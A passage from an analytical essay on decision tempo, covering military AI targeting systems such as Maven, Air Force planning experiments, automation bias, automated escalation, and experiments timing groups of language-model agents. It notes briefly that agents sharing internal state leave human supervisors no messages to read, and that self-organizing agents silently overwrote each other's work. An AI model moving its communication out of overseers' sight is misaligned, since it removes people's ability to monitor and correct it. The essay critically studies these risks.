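The choice of measure can also favour one structure. ELICIT can record when the first correct answer appears, or add up how many minutes each player has known it. Suppose a coordinator solves the problem 20 minutes into an hour-long game and tells nobody, while all 17 members of a free group solve it after 30 minutes. The hierarchy was ten minutes faster, but it scores 40 person-minutes and the free group scores 510. The total matters if everyone has to act on the answer, as Boyd's lieutenants did. If only the coordinator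 has to act, the total includes time that other players spent knowing an answer they didn't need.

Free sharing can also lead a group to settle on an answer too soon. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,620 people solved problems in networks of different shapes. It argues that a central core can help when a problem calls for wide exploration, because the core limits how much people at the edges copy from each other. In these cases, the bottleneck that slows a hierarchy may also keep its members from all making the same mistake.

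### Staff officers and planning software

The US Air Force's DASH experiments, held in Las Vegas in 2025, tested whether software could help battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation, work faster. The second experiment, in August, involved producing options for attacking a set of targets. The U.S. Department of War reports that software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the solutions were about as accurate as people's. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* adds that machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams.

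Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review the options for one problem, so the extra options are useful only if the software can also rank them. In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though the organizers thought a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that Major General Robert Claude described the algorithms as about 400 times faster than people but warned that not all of their plans were viable.

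The third experiment, in September, compared speed and quality more directly. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable. Machines took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable. If those times are for a single plan, people needed about 40 minutes for each viable plan and the best system needed about one minute. The best system was therefore faster than people without producing worse plans, although people and machines may each still produce worse plans when they have less time.

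These figures compare the best machine with typical people, but a fair test would compare the best with the best or the average with the average. The Air Force also describes the machines as up to 90 per cent faster, but going from 19 minutes to under one would save about 95 per cent, so the numbers probably don't all come from the same comparison. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the results with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said his team had observed no hallucinations (facts that a model makes up). Subtle errors would be harder to spot than invented facts, especially when reviewing a plan a minute.

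The experiments measured how long it took to produce plans but did not test the plans against an enemy. If a mission needs two hours of flying, cutting planning from 19 minutes to one shortens the whole cycle from 139 minutes to 121. A staff that has to replan while the aircraft are in the air would gain much more from faster planning.

### From short tasks to war

The results about awareness probably transfer best, because they agree across crews in simulators, crews in real aircraft and reconstructions of actual combat. The idea that a reaction only has to be fast *enough* should also hold outside games. A defender with an hour to block a bridge gains little by arriving after 20 minutes instead of 40, but loses the bridge by arriving after 70.

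It is harder to judge from these experiments how much acting faster would help in a war. Orders in StarCraft take effect almost immediately, the rules don't change during a game, and players know they can start again after losing. In a staff experiment, judges decide whether a plan is viable, whereas in Iraq a plausible programme of public works could fail for reasons that no judge would have listed. None of these tests lasted long enough for exhaustion, shortages or mistrust to build up, so they can't show whether a slower side collapses in the way Boyd described.

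A longer experiment could have two staffs fight a war game over several days, with a coin toss deciding whose orders reach their units half an hour late. Umpires would check each staff's understanding of the situation during the game to find out whether the delay damaged the slower side's orientation as well as its timing. The organizers would need to repeat this many times with different staffs, since each game produces only one result. Thompson and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to get a large sample: publish modified versions of StarCraft II and randomly assign players to different conditions. That could give a precise estimate of how much a delay hurts a player's performance, but it would leave out the people who pass on orders and carry them out.

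## Military AI in use and the speed of human approval

Armed forces now use software for much of the work between seeing a target and being ready to strike it, though officials say that people still approve every strike. These systems therefore offer some evidence of how much shorter a decision cycle becomes when machines speed up the steps around a human decision.

The broadest American effort is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a Pentagon initiative to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the US military services and their allies through shared networks. Military Times reports that the department is spending billions of dollars on it. Officials want "decision advantage", the ability to decide faster and more accurately than an adversary. This stated goal is broader than completing the OODA loop first.

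The best-known military AI software is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video, and Palantir later built it into a full command platform. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, draws yellow boxes around possible targets and proposes a weapon for each. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. An official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that its users doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, during that period.

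Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, list comparable systems in other forces, including Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. Army Technology reports the British Army's claim that its Project Asgard has cut a corps-level analysis of the battlefield from 72 hours to 60 minutes. But analysis is only one part of the cycle, and the army might still need days to move its units.

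### Recommended, approved and struck

The figures officials quote for Maven and Epic Fury measure different things. The table lists them side by side, with additions from RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, a commentary by Burak Oktenli, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

| Who gave the figure | What it counts | Average per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice Admiral Whitworth, head of a US intelligence agency, at a Palantir event | Targets that Maven can recommend | 1,000 | Tom's Hardware |
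| Admiral Cooper, the campaign's commander | Targets struck in the first 24 hours | Over 41 | RUSI |
| CSIS, a Washington think tank | Targets struck after the first three weeks | 13 to 21 | Newsmax |
| Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief | 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | 14 | Harper |

None of these figures measures approvals. If Maven can recommend 1,000 targets an hour, it can recommend them about 70 times as fast as American forces struck them. The campaign was then almost certainly limited by something other than the supply of recommendations, such as aircraft, munitions, approval or the number of targets worth hitting.

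Approval needn't have limited the rate of strikes either. Ten-minute reviews of each of the 342 targets struck on an average day would take 57 hours of work, which seven or eight people could do in ordinary shifts. But each target would still have to wait at least ten minutes, however many reviewers there were.

Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, "or one every 3.6 seconds". This is the tempo of a whole group, and the cycle time for each decision can be longer. If 20 people worked in parallel and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which still leaves very little time to ask who is in a building.

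Supporters also say that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that took 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. This is a claim about labour, and a hundredfold cut in staff could leave the time per target unchanged. It also compares exercises with a war, and armies acquired a lot of other technology in the 19 years between them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept the comparison but note that the first Maven trial, in 2020, did not go especially well.

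The strike totals are also weak evidence of fast decisions, because planners can prepare the targets for the first day of a war months ahead. In 2003, without Maven, coalition forces used about 29,000 bombs and missiles against Iraq in a month. Several weapons may hit one target, so the two campaigns aren't directly comparable, but a high volume of strikes doesn't require this kind of software.

Officials have also been vague about which software did what. In March 2026 Cooper said AI tools could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, but he named no systems, according to DefenseScoop. That spring the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in the war. By September Stanley was saying that Maven had helped strike the 13,000 targets. He may be right, but he has an interest in saying so, because he is responsible for the Pentagon's AI and wants Congress to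 fund more of it.

### One target from detection to assessment

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to checking the result the *kill chain*. *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, stresses that every stage has to work well, which is why Ukraine invests in data processing as well as weapons. Suppose a satellite image shows what may be a rocket launcher beside a warehouse. The table shows how this possible target would move through a system like Maven.

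| Step | What software can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Searching images for anything like a launcher | Waiting for a satellite or drone to pass |
| Confirmation | Collecting older images and reports about the site | Judging whether it is a launcher, and whether the reports are current |
| Legal review | Comparing the location with no-strike zones | Weighing likely civilian deaths against the military gain |
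| Choice of weapon | Listing the units and munitions that could reach it | Deciding between this target and others that need the same unit |
| Approval | Laying out the options for the commander | The commander's own decision |
| Order | Sending coordinates and instructions to the unit | The crew's preparation |
| Strike | Very little | The flight to the target |
| Assessment | Comparing images from before and after | Getting a clear image, and deciding whether to strike again |

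Software saves the most time in searching, collecting and sending information. For instance, once a person has approved a target, Maven can send the fire order straight to the Army's artillery software. This saves the time spent retyping coordinates and avoids the errors retyping can introduce.

Confirmation and legal review are harder to shorten, because the reviewer has to form an opinion as well as receive information. A commander who gets ten proposals at once also has to compare them, as with the thousands of options that software produced in the DASH experiments. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a newer tool, built on AI agents, that would send commanders even more proposals. Getting new options within seconds helps most when a target has moved and the commander already knows what he wants to achieve.

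When the rest of the chain gets faster, supplies can become the slow step, because artillery that fires sooner also runs out of ammunition sooner. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Army units still report their stocks in documents known for being incomplete and inaccurate, and planners arrange deliveries by voice, email and chat. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses of AI, but not yet at connecting its supply chains for a war of three or six months.

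### The three-day air plan

The planning of air strikes provides actual hours for each stage. American doctrine allows 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. The stages overlap, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco set out:

- Senior staff turn the guidance into written direction (72 to 60 hours before flying starts).
- Planners develop targets and agree on a ranked list (60 to 36 hours before).
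- They choose weapons for each target, then assign aircraft, crews and tankers (48 to 18 hours before).
- They write the order that gives every aircraft its target, call sign, radio frequency and refuelling time (18 to 12 hours before).

The kind of software parcel companies use could assign the aircraft in minutes. With review and corrections, that step might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. Writing the order could take only as long as checking it. If assigning aircraft took three hours instead of 15, writing the order took one instead of six, and nothing else changed, the cycle would drop from 72 hours to 55. That would be useful, but the cycle would still take more than two days, rather than "seconds". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect faster target development to save more time, but they still want experienced people to match weapons to targets.

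Reassigning aircraft faster would also help with late changes. In 2003 General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq, was repeatedly frustrated that he couldn't move a few dozen known targets into the plan for the next day or two. Moving one aircraft means moving its tanker and escort, which disrupts other missions. Software that works through these knock-on changes would shorten the delay between a new decision and acting on it, even if routine planning still took days. Air forces already keep a few aircraft on standby for urgent targets, so they don't need three days to respond to everything.

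This proposed system doesn't exist yet, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the main obstacle is access to data. Much of the information sits in spreadsheets and slides that each unit keeps in its own format, and security rules often force staffs to work on separate copies. Someone may move a building to the no-strike list while a planner elsewhere is using yesterday's version. A shared, current list would make planning faster and safer, so working faster doesn't always reduce accuracy.

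### Time to check

On the first day of Epic Fury, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings from the US military's investigation indicate that the targeting data were about nine years old. The building had once been part of the military compound next door.

In his RUSI commentary, Oktenli blames the pace of the campaign, which he thinks left no time for anyone to check the data. He contrasts the campaign with Operation Midnight Hammer in June 2025, when seven American bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites in about 25 minutes. Planners had matched the weapons to the targets over several years, so the crews had few important choices left. Oktenli concedes that a handful of sites under long observation is a much easier problem than thousands of targets.

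He doesn't show that AI software selected the school or that a slower staff would have noticed the mistake. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 on bad information, long before Maven. But he is persuasive on the narrower point that nobody in the process was required to ask how old the data were. A fix needn't slow targeting much. Software could hold back any target without a recent image, which would delay only the targets that need another look.

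Oktenli also worries that the decision cycle could leave allied commanders no time to refuse a strike. In a coalition, a national commander can refuse to take part in a strike that breaks his country's rules, which officers call playing a red card. Before he can do so, he needs time to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis.

Even with enough time, a reviewer may simply agree with the machine. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* raises this worry about Maven. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations, even when these were demonstrably wrong. If 50 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong and reviewers accept 70 per cent of those, human approval adds delay but catches only 15 of the bad targets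 and lets 35 through. There seems to be no published acceptance rate for Maven's own reviewers, though it would be more informative than most of the speed figures.

Errors can also build up before anything reaches a reviewer. Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that these systems chain together several algorithms, each with its own flaws. If a result depends on four tools all being right, and each is independently right 95 per cent of the time, the result is correct only about 81 per cent of the time.

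### Speed figures without outcomes

Public claims about results are much rarer than claims about speed. Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026) reports one from the head of Air Force special operations, who said that an AI tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days and sent data to cockpits within two to three seconds. But nobody can observe the losses that would have happened without the tool, and the estimate comes from the force that uses it.

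An independent investigation, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), found instead that civilian harm increased in Somalia after American forces introduced Maven's algorithms there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. The increase alone doesn't show that Maven was the cause, since the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year. The number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified, so outsiders can't compare those strikes with others.

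Shabibi also describes a 2019 case from the American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software helped find the vehicle faster but didn't help anyone learn who was in it.

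A proper test would record when each target was detected, nominated, approved and struck, how many nominations the reviewers rejected, and what each strike hit. It would compare units with and without the software on similar targets. The armed forces probably have most of these records but have good reasons not to publish them during a war.

### Daniels and the case for slower uses

Officials argue that they have little choice. In *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), on a US Army blog, James Giordano and Elise Annett warn that opponents with AI may act faster than forces directed only by humans can counter. The argument is strongest for missile defence, where a ship may have seconds to react, and weaker for a planned strike on a fixed target such as a bridge, where there is more time to decide.

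In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, written for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Daniels (2021) thinks the OODA frame has narrowed military thinking about AI. Planners who talk of outpacing an enemy's loop tend to assume that the enemy thinks as they do and has similar information. They also measure speed when they should care about making good decisions at the right moment. As more people and systems join the loop, an enemy has more places to corrupt the information, and rushing makes that corruption more harmful.

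Daniels describes the simple loop more than Boyd's own sketch, but this hardly matters because he is criticizing the version militaries use. Some of his technical doubts now look dated. In 2021 he thought contested battlefields might be a poor place to start with AI, but armed forces have since used it there. His suggestion to begin with logistics and maintenance looks better now that ammunition and supply have become the slow steps.

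The enemy can also attack the network that the software depends on. Military Times reports that Russian jamming has forced Ukrainian small-unit leaders to make important decisions with incomplete information and little guidance. The retired officer John Spencer calls the all-seeing eye "a myth", and Jon Macaskill, a former Navy SEAL, fears that the services are losing veterans who know how quickly information about a battle can become wrong. Both men are drawing on experience, not measurements. Still, a lieutenant who has learned to wait for a better-informed headquarters is poorly prepared when headquarters loses its information. Maven could support mission command by giving her the same information as her general, but it could also weaken mission command if the general is tempted to make her decisions.

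### Predicting and acting

A stronger criticism comes from the US Army War College, where White (2026) argues in *Untying the OODA Loop* that automation is turning the loop into a straight line in three stages. First, software merges observation and orientation into instant recognition, as when an F-35 fighter combines its sensors into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, it anticipates what the enemy may do. Finally, it predicts one outcome, attaches a confidence score and acts if the score passes a threshold. A person sets the threshold beforehand but makes no decision when the software acts.

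White calls the last stage "predict-act". His examples include the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, and Ukrainian drones that steer themselves through the final seconds of an attack. American air defences could already fire automatically in the 1980s if their operators switched that mode on.

White fears that a system that predicts without understanding loses the ability to adapt, which Boyd's theory relies on. An enemy could feed the system false signals to provoke a predictable response, or do something that is not in its training data.

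The examples don't quite support the claim that feedback disappears. The Phalanx tracks both the incoming missile and its own shells and corrects its aim, so it runs a very fast loop. But it has no feedback on whether the object *should* be a target. People used to supply that feedback, and it can fail even when they are present. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews shot down a British and an American aircraft after their Patriot air-defence systems misidentified the planes as missiles.

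White wants commanders to decide before a fight how much certainty to require from AI systems. They would require near-certainty in a tense peacetime crisis and less once missiles are flying. Specialists would test their own side's systems by trying to fool them, and staffs would sometimes have to reconstruct a machine's plan by hand. Setting certainty thresholds in advance resembles mission command, but a fixed threshold lacks a good lieutenant's ability to notice when orders no longer serve their purpose.

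Also, high thresholds protect people only if the confidence scores are accurate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers. A rule requiring 99 per cent confidence would not stop a mistake that the software scores at 99.5 per cent.

### When both sides automate

The worst case in White's article is two such systems facing each other. A faulty sensor leads one side's software to predict an attack and act first. The other side's software detects that action and responds, and the two countries may be fighting before their leaders know there is a crisis. He compares this to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped erase roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

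The rules each side follows in responding determine whether such a spiral grows or dies out, and its speed determines how long people have to stop it. If each response is 20 per cent stronger than the action it answers, the tenth is about six times as strong as the original action, but if each is 20 per cent weaker, the tenth is only about a tenth as strong. People have ten days to intervene before the tenth response if there is one response a day, but only ten minutes if there is one a minute.

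Whether real systems would escalate is uncertain. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that widespread use of AI and autonomous systems could lead to inadvertent escalation. The machines in the game also didn't respond to signals of restraint as well as people might. A wargame can show a plausible route to war but not how likely that route is, because the results depend on how the designers and players imagine the machines.

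White proposes automatic "circuit-breakers" and defensive or passive responses as the default. The flash crash offers some support for this idea, because prices began to recover soon after an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds. But that exchange could stop every trader in the contract, while nobody can pause the forces of two hostile states at once. A government that programs its own forces to wait has to trust that the other side's software will not exploit the pause.

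## Experiments with groups of AI agents

The calculations about large groups of fast agents relied on invented figures for coordination overhead. Researchers have measured some of that overhead by giving the same task to one AI agent and to a group. The groups are small, usually two to ten agents, and the tasks are mostly coding, research and puzzles. The agents run on language models, which read and write text in word fragments called tokens.

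### Five ways to organize the same agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks covering financial analysis, web research, office work, software repair, command-line jobs and a planning game based on Minecraft. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure, and gave every structure the same total token budget so that a group couldn't score higher just by doing more work.

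| Structure | How the agents coordinate | Average success | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | – | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | No messages; a final step joins their results | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Free messaging | Everyone debates with everyone in rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Central coordinator | One agent assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Coordinator plus messaging | Both of these | 45.2% | 44.3 |

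On average, groups that communicated did about as well as a single agent but took 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns, where a turn is one step of reasoning and the response that follows.

Kim and colleagues call a group "decentralized" when its agents message each other freely, but Boyd meant something different. These agents debate until they agree, so none of them can act on its own judgement as Boyd's lieutenants could. The study's independent agents can act on their own judgement, but they never hear from each other. So the study doesn't include a group whose members act alone on a shared, current picture of the situation.

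### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time and a group with a coordinator 63.1 per cent. In the group, one agent read regulatory news, another read company filings, and a third looked at the effects on operations. None of the three needed another's results to start, and the coordinator combined their findings.

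In the Minecraft game, a lone agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, a group with a coordinator 28.2 per cent and a group of independent agents 17 per cent. To make a stone wall, a lone agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A group gave one agent the research, another the inventory check and a third the crafting. But the look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. The messages between them used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

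Adding agents also tended to hurt performance when one agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is a rough rule, though, since letting agents message each other freely raised success on the office tasks from 62.9 to 66.4 per cent. The study also tested efficiency, because it fixed the token budget. An operator in a hurry could give each agent a full budget, so the results may understate what a group can do when cost doesn't matter.

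Kim and colleagues also tested groups of up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, it peaked with fewer agents when they messaged each other freely. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance similarly rose and then fell as agents were added, while token use grew as the square of their number, roughly as expected from Gunther's pairwise term. On logic problems, one model's accuracy fell by about 27 per cent between one agent and eight.

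### Minutes instead of turns

The number of turns a group of agents takes is a poor measure of its tempo. On a fixed budget, more turns means shorter turns, and several agents can act at the same time. Whether the group finishes first depends on how long its members wait for each other, which the number of turns doesn't measure.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed teams of one to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) on coding jobs of 20 subtasks. In the most divisible jobs, 18 of the subtasks were independent, and in the least divisible, 16 depended on one another. In one experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand. In the other, the agents chose their own subtasks and messaged each other about their choices.

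When their work was assigned, teams finished the most divisible jobs about 2.2 times as fast as one agent. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup for these jobs would be 1.8 with two agents and 3.6 with five. Teams finished the least divisible jobs only 1.13 times as fast, although they used nearly six times as many tokens. Across all the jobs, the median speedup was 1.36 with assigned work and 0.88 when the agents organized themselves, which means the typical self-organizing team took about 14 per cent longer than one agent.

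The comparison favours assigned work, so the result is weaker evidence against decentralized forces than it looks. The researchers divided the job beforehand and didn't count the time that took, but a real coordinator would have to spend time dividing it. The self-organizing agents also had no main effort or other clear rule for deciding who does what.

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) studied longer jobs by asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build whole programs, alone or with permission to delegate. When allowed to delegate, the main agent typically started seven to ten sub-agents. The NL2Repo benchmark supplies only a written description of the program, while ProgramBench also supplies a working copy to imitate.

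| Model and benchmark | One agent (minutes) | With sub-agents (minutes) | Gain in tests passed (percentage points) | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 26.6 | 19.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 39.3 | 40.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 18.0 | 24.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 60.8 | 52.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 times |

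So seven to ten helpers saved about a quarter of the time at best, and in one case made the job take a third longer. These times run until the agent decides it has finished, which may be too early, so scores at fixed times are more informative. After five minutes on NL2Repo, the groups passed 47 per cent of the tests and single agents 17 per cent. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, but ProgramBench tests the complete program, which can't run until an agent writes the file that connects the modules. Groups typically wrote that file after 11.6 minutes and single agents after 9.0, so the groups had no early lead on ProgramBench.

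Groups did better on very long jobs. In runs of several hours, Lyu and colleagues told the main agent to value speed above cost and use up to 20 sub-agents. Once the group had a working program, it was ahead at any given time. On one job, building a tool for comparing files, the group finished with a clearly higher score in less than half the time, though it spent several times as much per hour.

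A group's members may not work at the same time. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), 24.3 per cent of Codex's runs created sub-agents whose work never overlapped. For the competing products Claude Code and Kimi Code, the figures were 1.7 and 2.8 per cent. Some measures of time saved can also mislead. *SwarmBench* (2026) divides the total time of all model and tool operations by the elapsed time. If three agents each spend ten minutes reading the same file at once, this measure shows a threefold gain, although one agent would also have finished in ten minutes.

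These experiments compare groups of agents with single agents, not with people. If one agent is 50 times as fast as a person, a team with a speedup of 0.88 is still 44 times as fast. The operator has wasted money on the extra agents but keeps most of the speed advantage over people.

The experiments also measure how long a group takes to finish a fixed job, whereas Boyd cared about how quickly a side responds to something new. Researchers could measure response time by changing the specification halfway through a job and recording when the last agent stops working from the old version.

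### Where the time goes

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, identify two costs that can make a group slower than one agent. An agent working alone reads the request, makes decisions along the way and keeps them in its memory. If it hands part of the job to another agent, the newcomer gets a short instruction that leaves most of those decisions out. The newcomer then has to read the same files again to recover them, which Lin and colleagues call re-exploration, or guess. Afterwards somebody has to reconcile the results, which they call alignment. Splitting a job saves time only if

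longest part + re-exploration + alignment < sum of all the parts

If the parts take 10, 8, 6 and 6 minutes, one agent needs 30 minutes. Four agents need 10 minutes plus the two extra delays, so they finish sooner only if those delays total less than 20 minutes.

A handover can also go wrong unnoticed. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the meaning of messages can drift over several exchanges even when no single step contains an obvious error.

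*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents lose when each has only part of the information. It used 32 puzzles that one agent could usually solve with all the facts, and gave half the facts to each of two copies of the same model. Across 11 models, the weakest lost about half their success and even the strongest lost some. Failing pairs invented facts, didn't ask each other for what was missing, answered without combining the two halves, or accepted an answer without recalculating it. Instructions aimed at these four faults recovered about 38 per cent of the loss.

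Independent agents pass on mistakes because nobody checks their work. In Kim and colleagues' study, they failed tasks only about 1.2 times as often as one agent. The study reports that errors grow 17-fold in such groups, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator, but it estimates these figures from the extra work in the agents' records, not from failed tasks. Coordinators caught some errors. Agents forgot or ignored something already established in 8.3 per cent of cases with a coordinator, compared with 16 to 25 per cent for agents working alone. Groups with coordinators still didn't succeed more often overall, so the drawbacks of checking seem to have roughly cancelled out its benefits.

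Conflicting edits are a problem mainly when several agents change the same thing. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' self-organizing teams, agents silently erased each other's work by writing to the same file at once, replaced files that another agent had finished, or started a subtask before the piece it depended on existed. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work. *CooperBench* (2026) tests pairs of agents that each add a feature to the same program. The features are compatible but require changes to overlapping code. Pairs succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half as often as one agent that added both features. The paired agents misjudged what their partners would do and overwrote changes that they thought would merge cleanly.

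A coordinator can prevent many such collisions, but agents may have to queue for it. If each agent works for 20 minutes and the coordinator needs two minutes to check each result, 11 agents keep it fully busy. With 22 agents, each one waits an extra 22 minutes per cycle and the group produces no more than 11 would. Fixed assignments also leave a team waiting for its slowest member. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams, the slowest agent typically finished 2.6 seconds behind the average in each round when work was assigned and 1.4 seconds behind when agents could pick up whatever was unfinished, so self-organization had at least this advantage.

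Operators can shorten these delays by limiting which agents communicate with each other, but this may not work if the whole group needs a single answer. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compares networks of 4 to 100 agents in which each agent could message only the agents it was linked to. The agents reached agreement consistently only when every agent was linked to every other agent.

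### Sharing a picture in advance

Boyd thought that people who share an aim and an understanding of the situation can act together with few messages. The independent agents in Kim and colleagues' experiments sent each other no messages and did worst, but they had little in common beyond their original instructions. This result shows that removing messages isn't enough to produce implicit coordination.

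Lin and colleagues come closer to testing Boyd's claim. In their system, each worker starts as a copy of the coordinator's session, so it inherits what the coordinator has read and decided. Before the workers begin, the coordinator writes down shared conventions, such as names, formats and how the parts should connect. This is an explicit message, but it is needed only once per stage. A scheduler divides a stage among workers only when doing so should save time.

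On nine coding, writing and planning jobs, the system was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, with the same model and similar quality. The researchers removed one feature at a time on four of the jobs. Output per second fell by 28 per cent without the inherited session, by 24 per cent without the conventions and by 32 per cent without the scheduler. A shared picture and agreed conventions saved time, as Boyd would have expected, but leaving closely connected work to one agent helped at least as much. In a mathematics reference book, for example, output rose from 34–41 words a second to 45–51 when one agent wrote all four cross-referenced appendices.

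Lin and colleagues designed the tasks themselves, and another Claude model graded the results, so an independent test might find a smaller advantage. Still, copying a session gives a worker the coordinator's current picture of the situation almost at once, which identical training alone can't do.

Robots running different language models can also coordinate through a shared picture of their surroundings instead of conversation. In *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026), such robots used a common computer model for this. In a sorting task, they succeeded about as often as robots that talked, with less than a seventieth of the communication.

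Some explicit messages save time too. *MPAC* (2026) separates the time agents spend deciding from the time they spend waiting for each other or redoing work. When agents announced their intended changes before starting, coordination time fell from 69 seconds to 3, and the whole job went 4.8 times as fast. These figures come from the protocol's designers, and the saving depends on how inefficient the alternative was. But they fit the evidence from military command that removing waits matters more than sending fewer messages.

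### Copies and mixed teams

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether copies of one model need fewer messages than different models do. Such a test would count the messages that pairs of copies and pairs of different but equally capable models need to reach the same result.

The existing comparisons measure success and mix strong models with weak ones. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 out of 1 and two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35. A mixed pair scored 0.73, well above the 0.61 midpoint between those scores, so any loss from mixing the models was evidently smaller than the gain from having one strong partner. Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams that messaged freely scored 2 points higher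 than teams using only the stronger model.

Copies of the same model don't necessarily work well together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tests teams of identical models that have had no practice together. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 17.5 per cent for coordination at the hardest level. Specialized agents did about as poorly, at 17.6 per cent, even after training for a billion steps.

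Copies of the same model do have one technical advantage. They can share their internal numerical state directly instead of turning it into text, whereas different models generally store this state in incompatible forms. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that agents sharing internal state worked about four times as fast as agents exchanging text, and used 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) reports a much smaller gain, with an estimated 2.4 seconds per problem when sharing state and 3.0 when exchanging text, and the agents had to transfer an average of 279 megabytes. A human supervisor also has no messages to read when agents share state in this way.

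### What better models may change

Many coordination failures come from the agents' habits, which seem likely to fade. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, working in pairs reduced performance less for more capable models, and a few lines of instructions removed more than a third of the loss. *CooperBench* and the study by Kim and colleagues both tested models from around the time of GPT-5, so newer agents may well have fewer of these failures.

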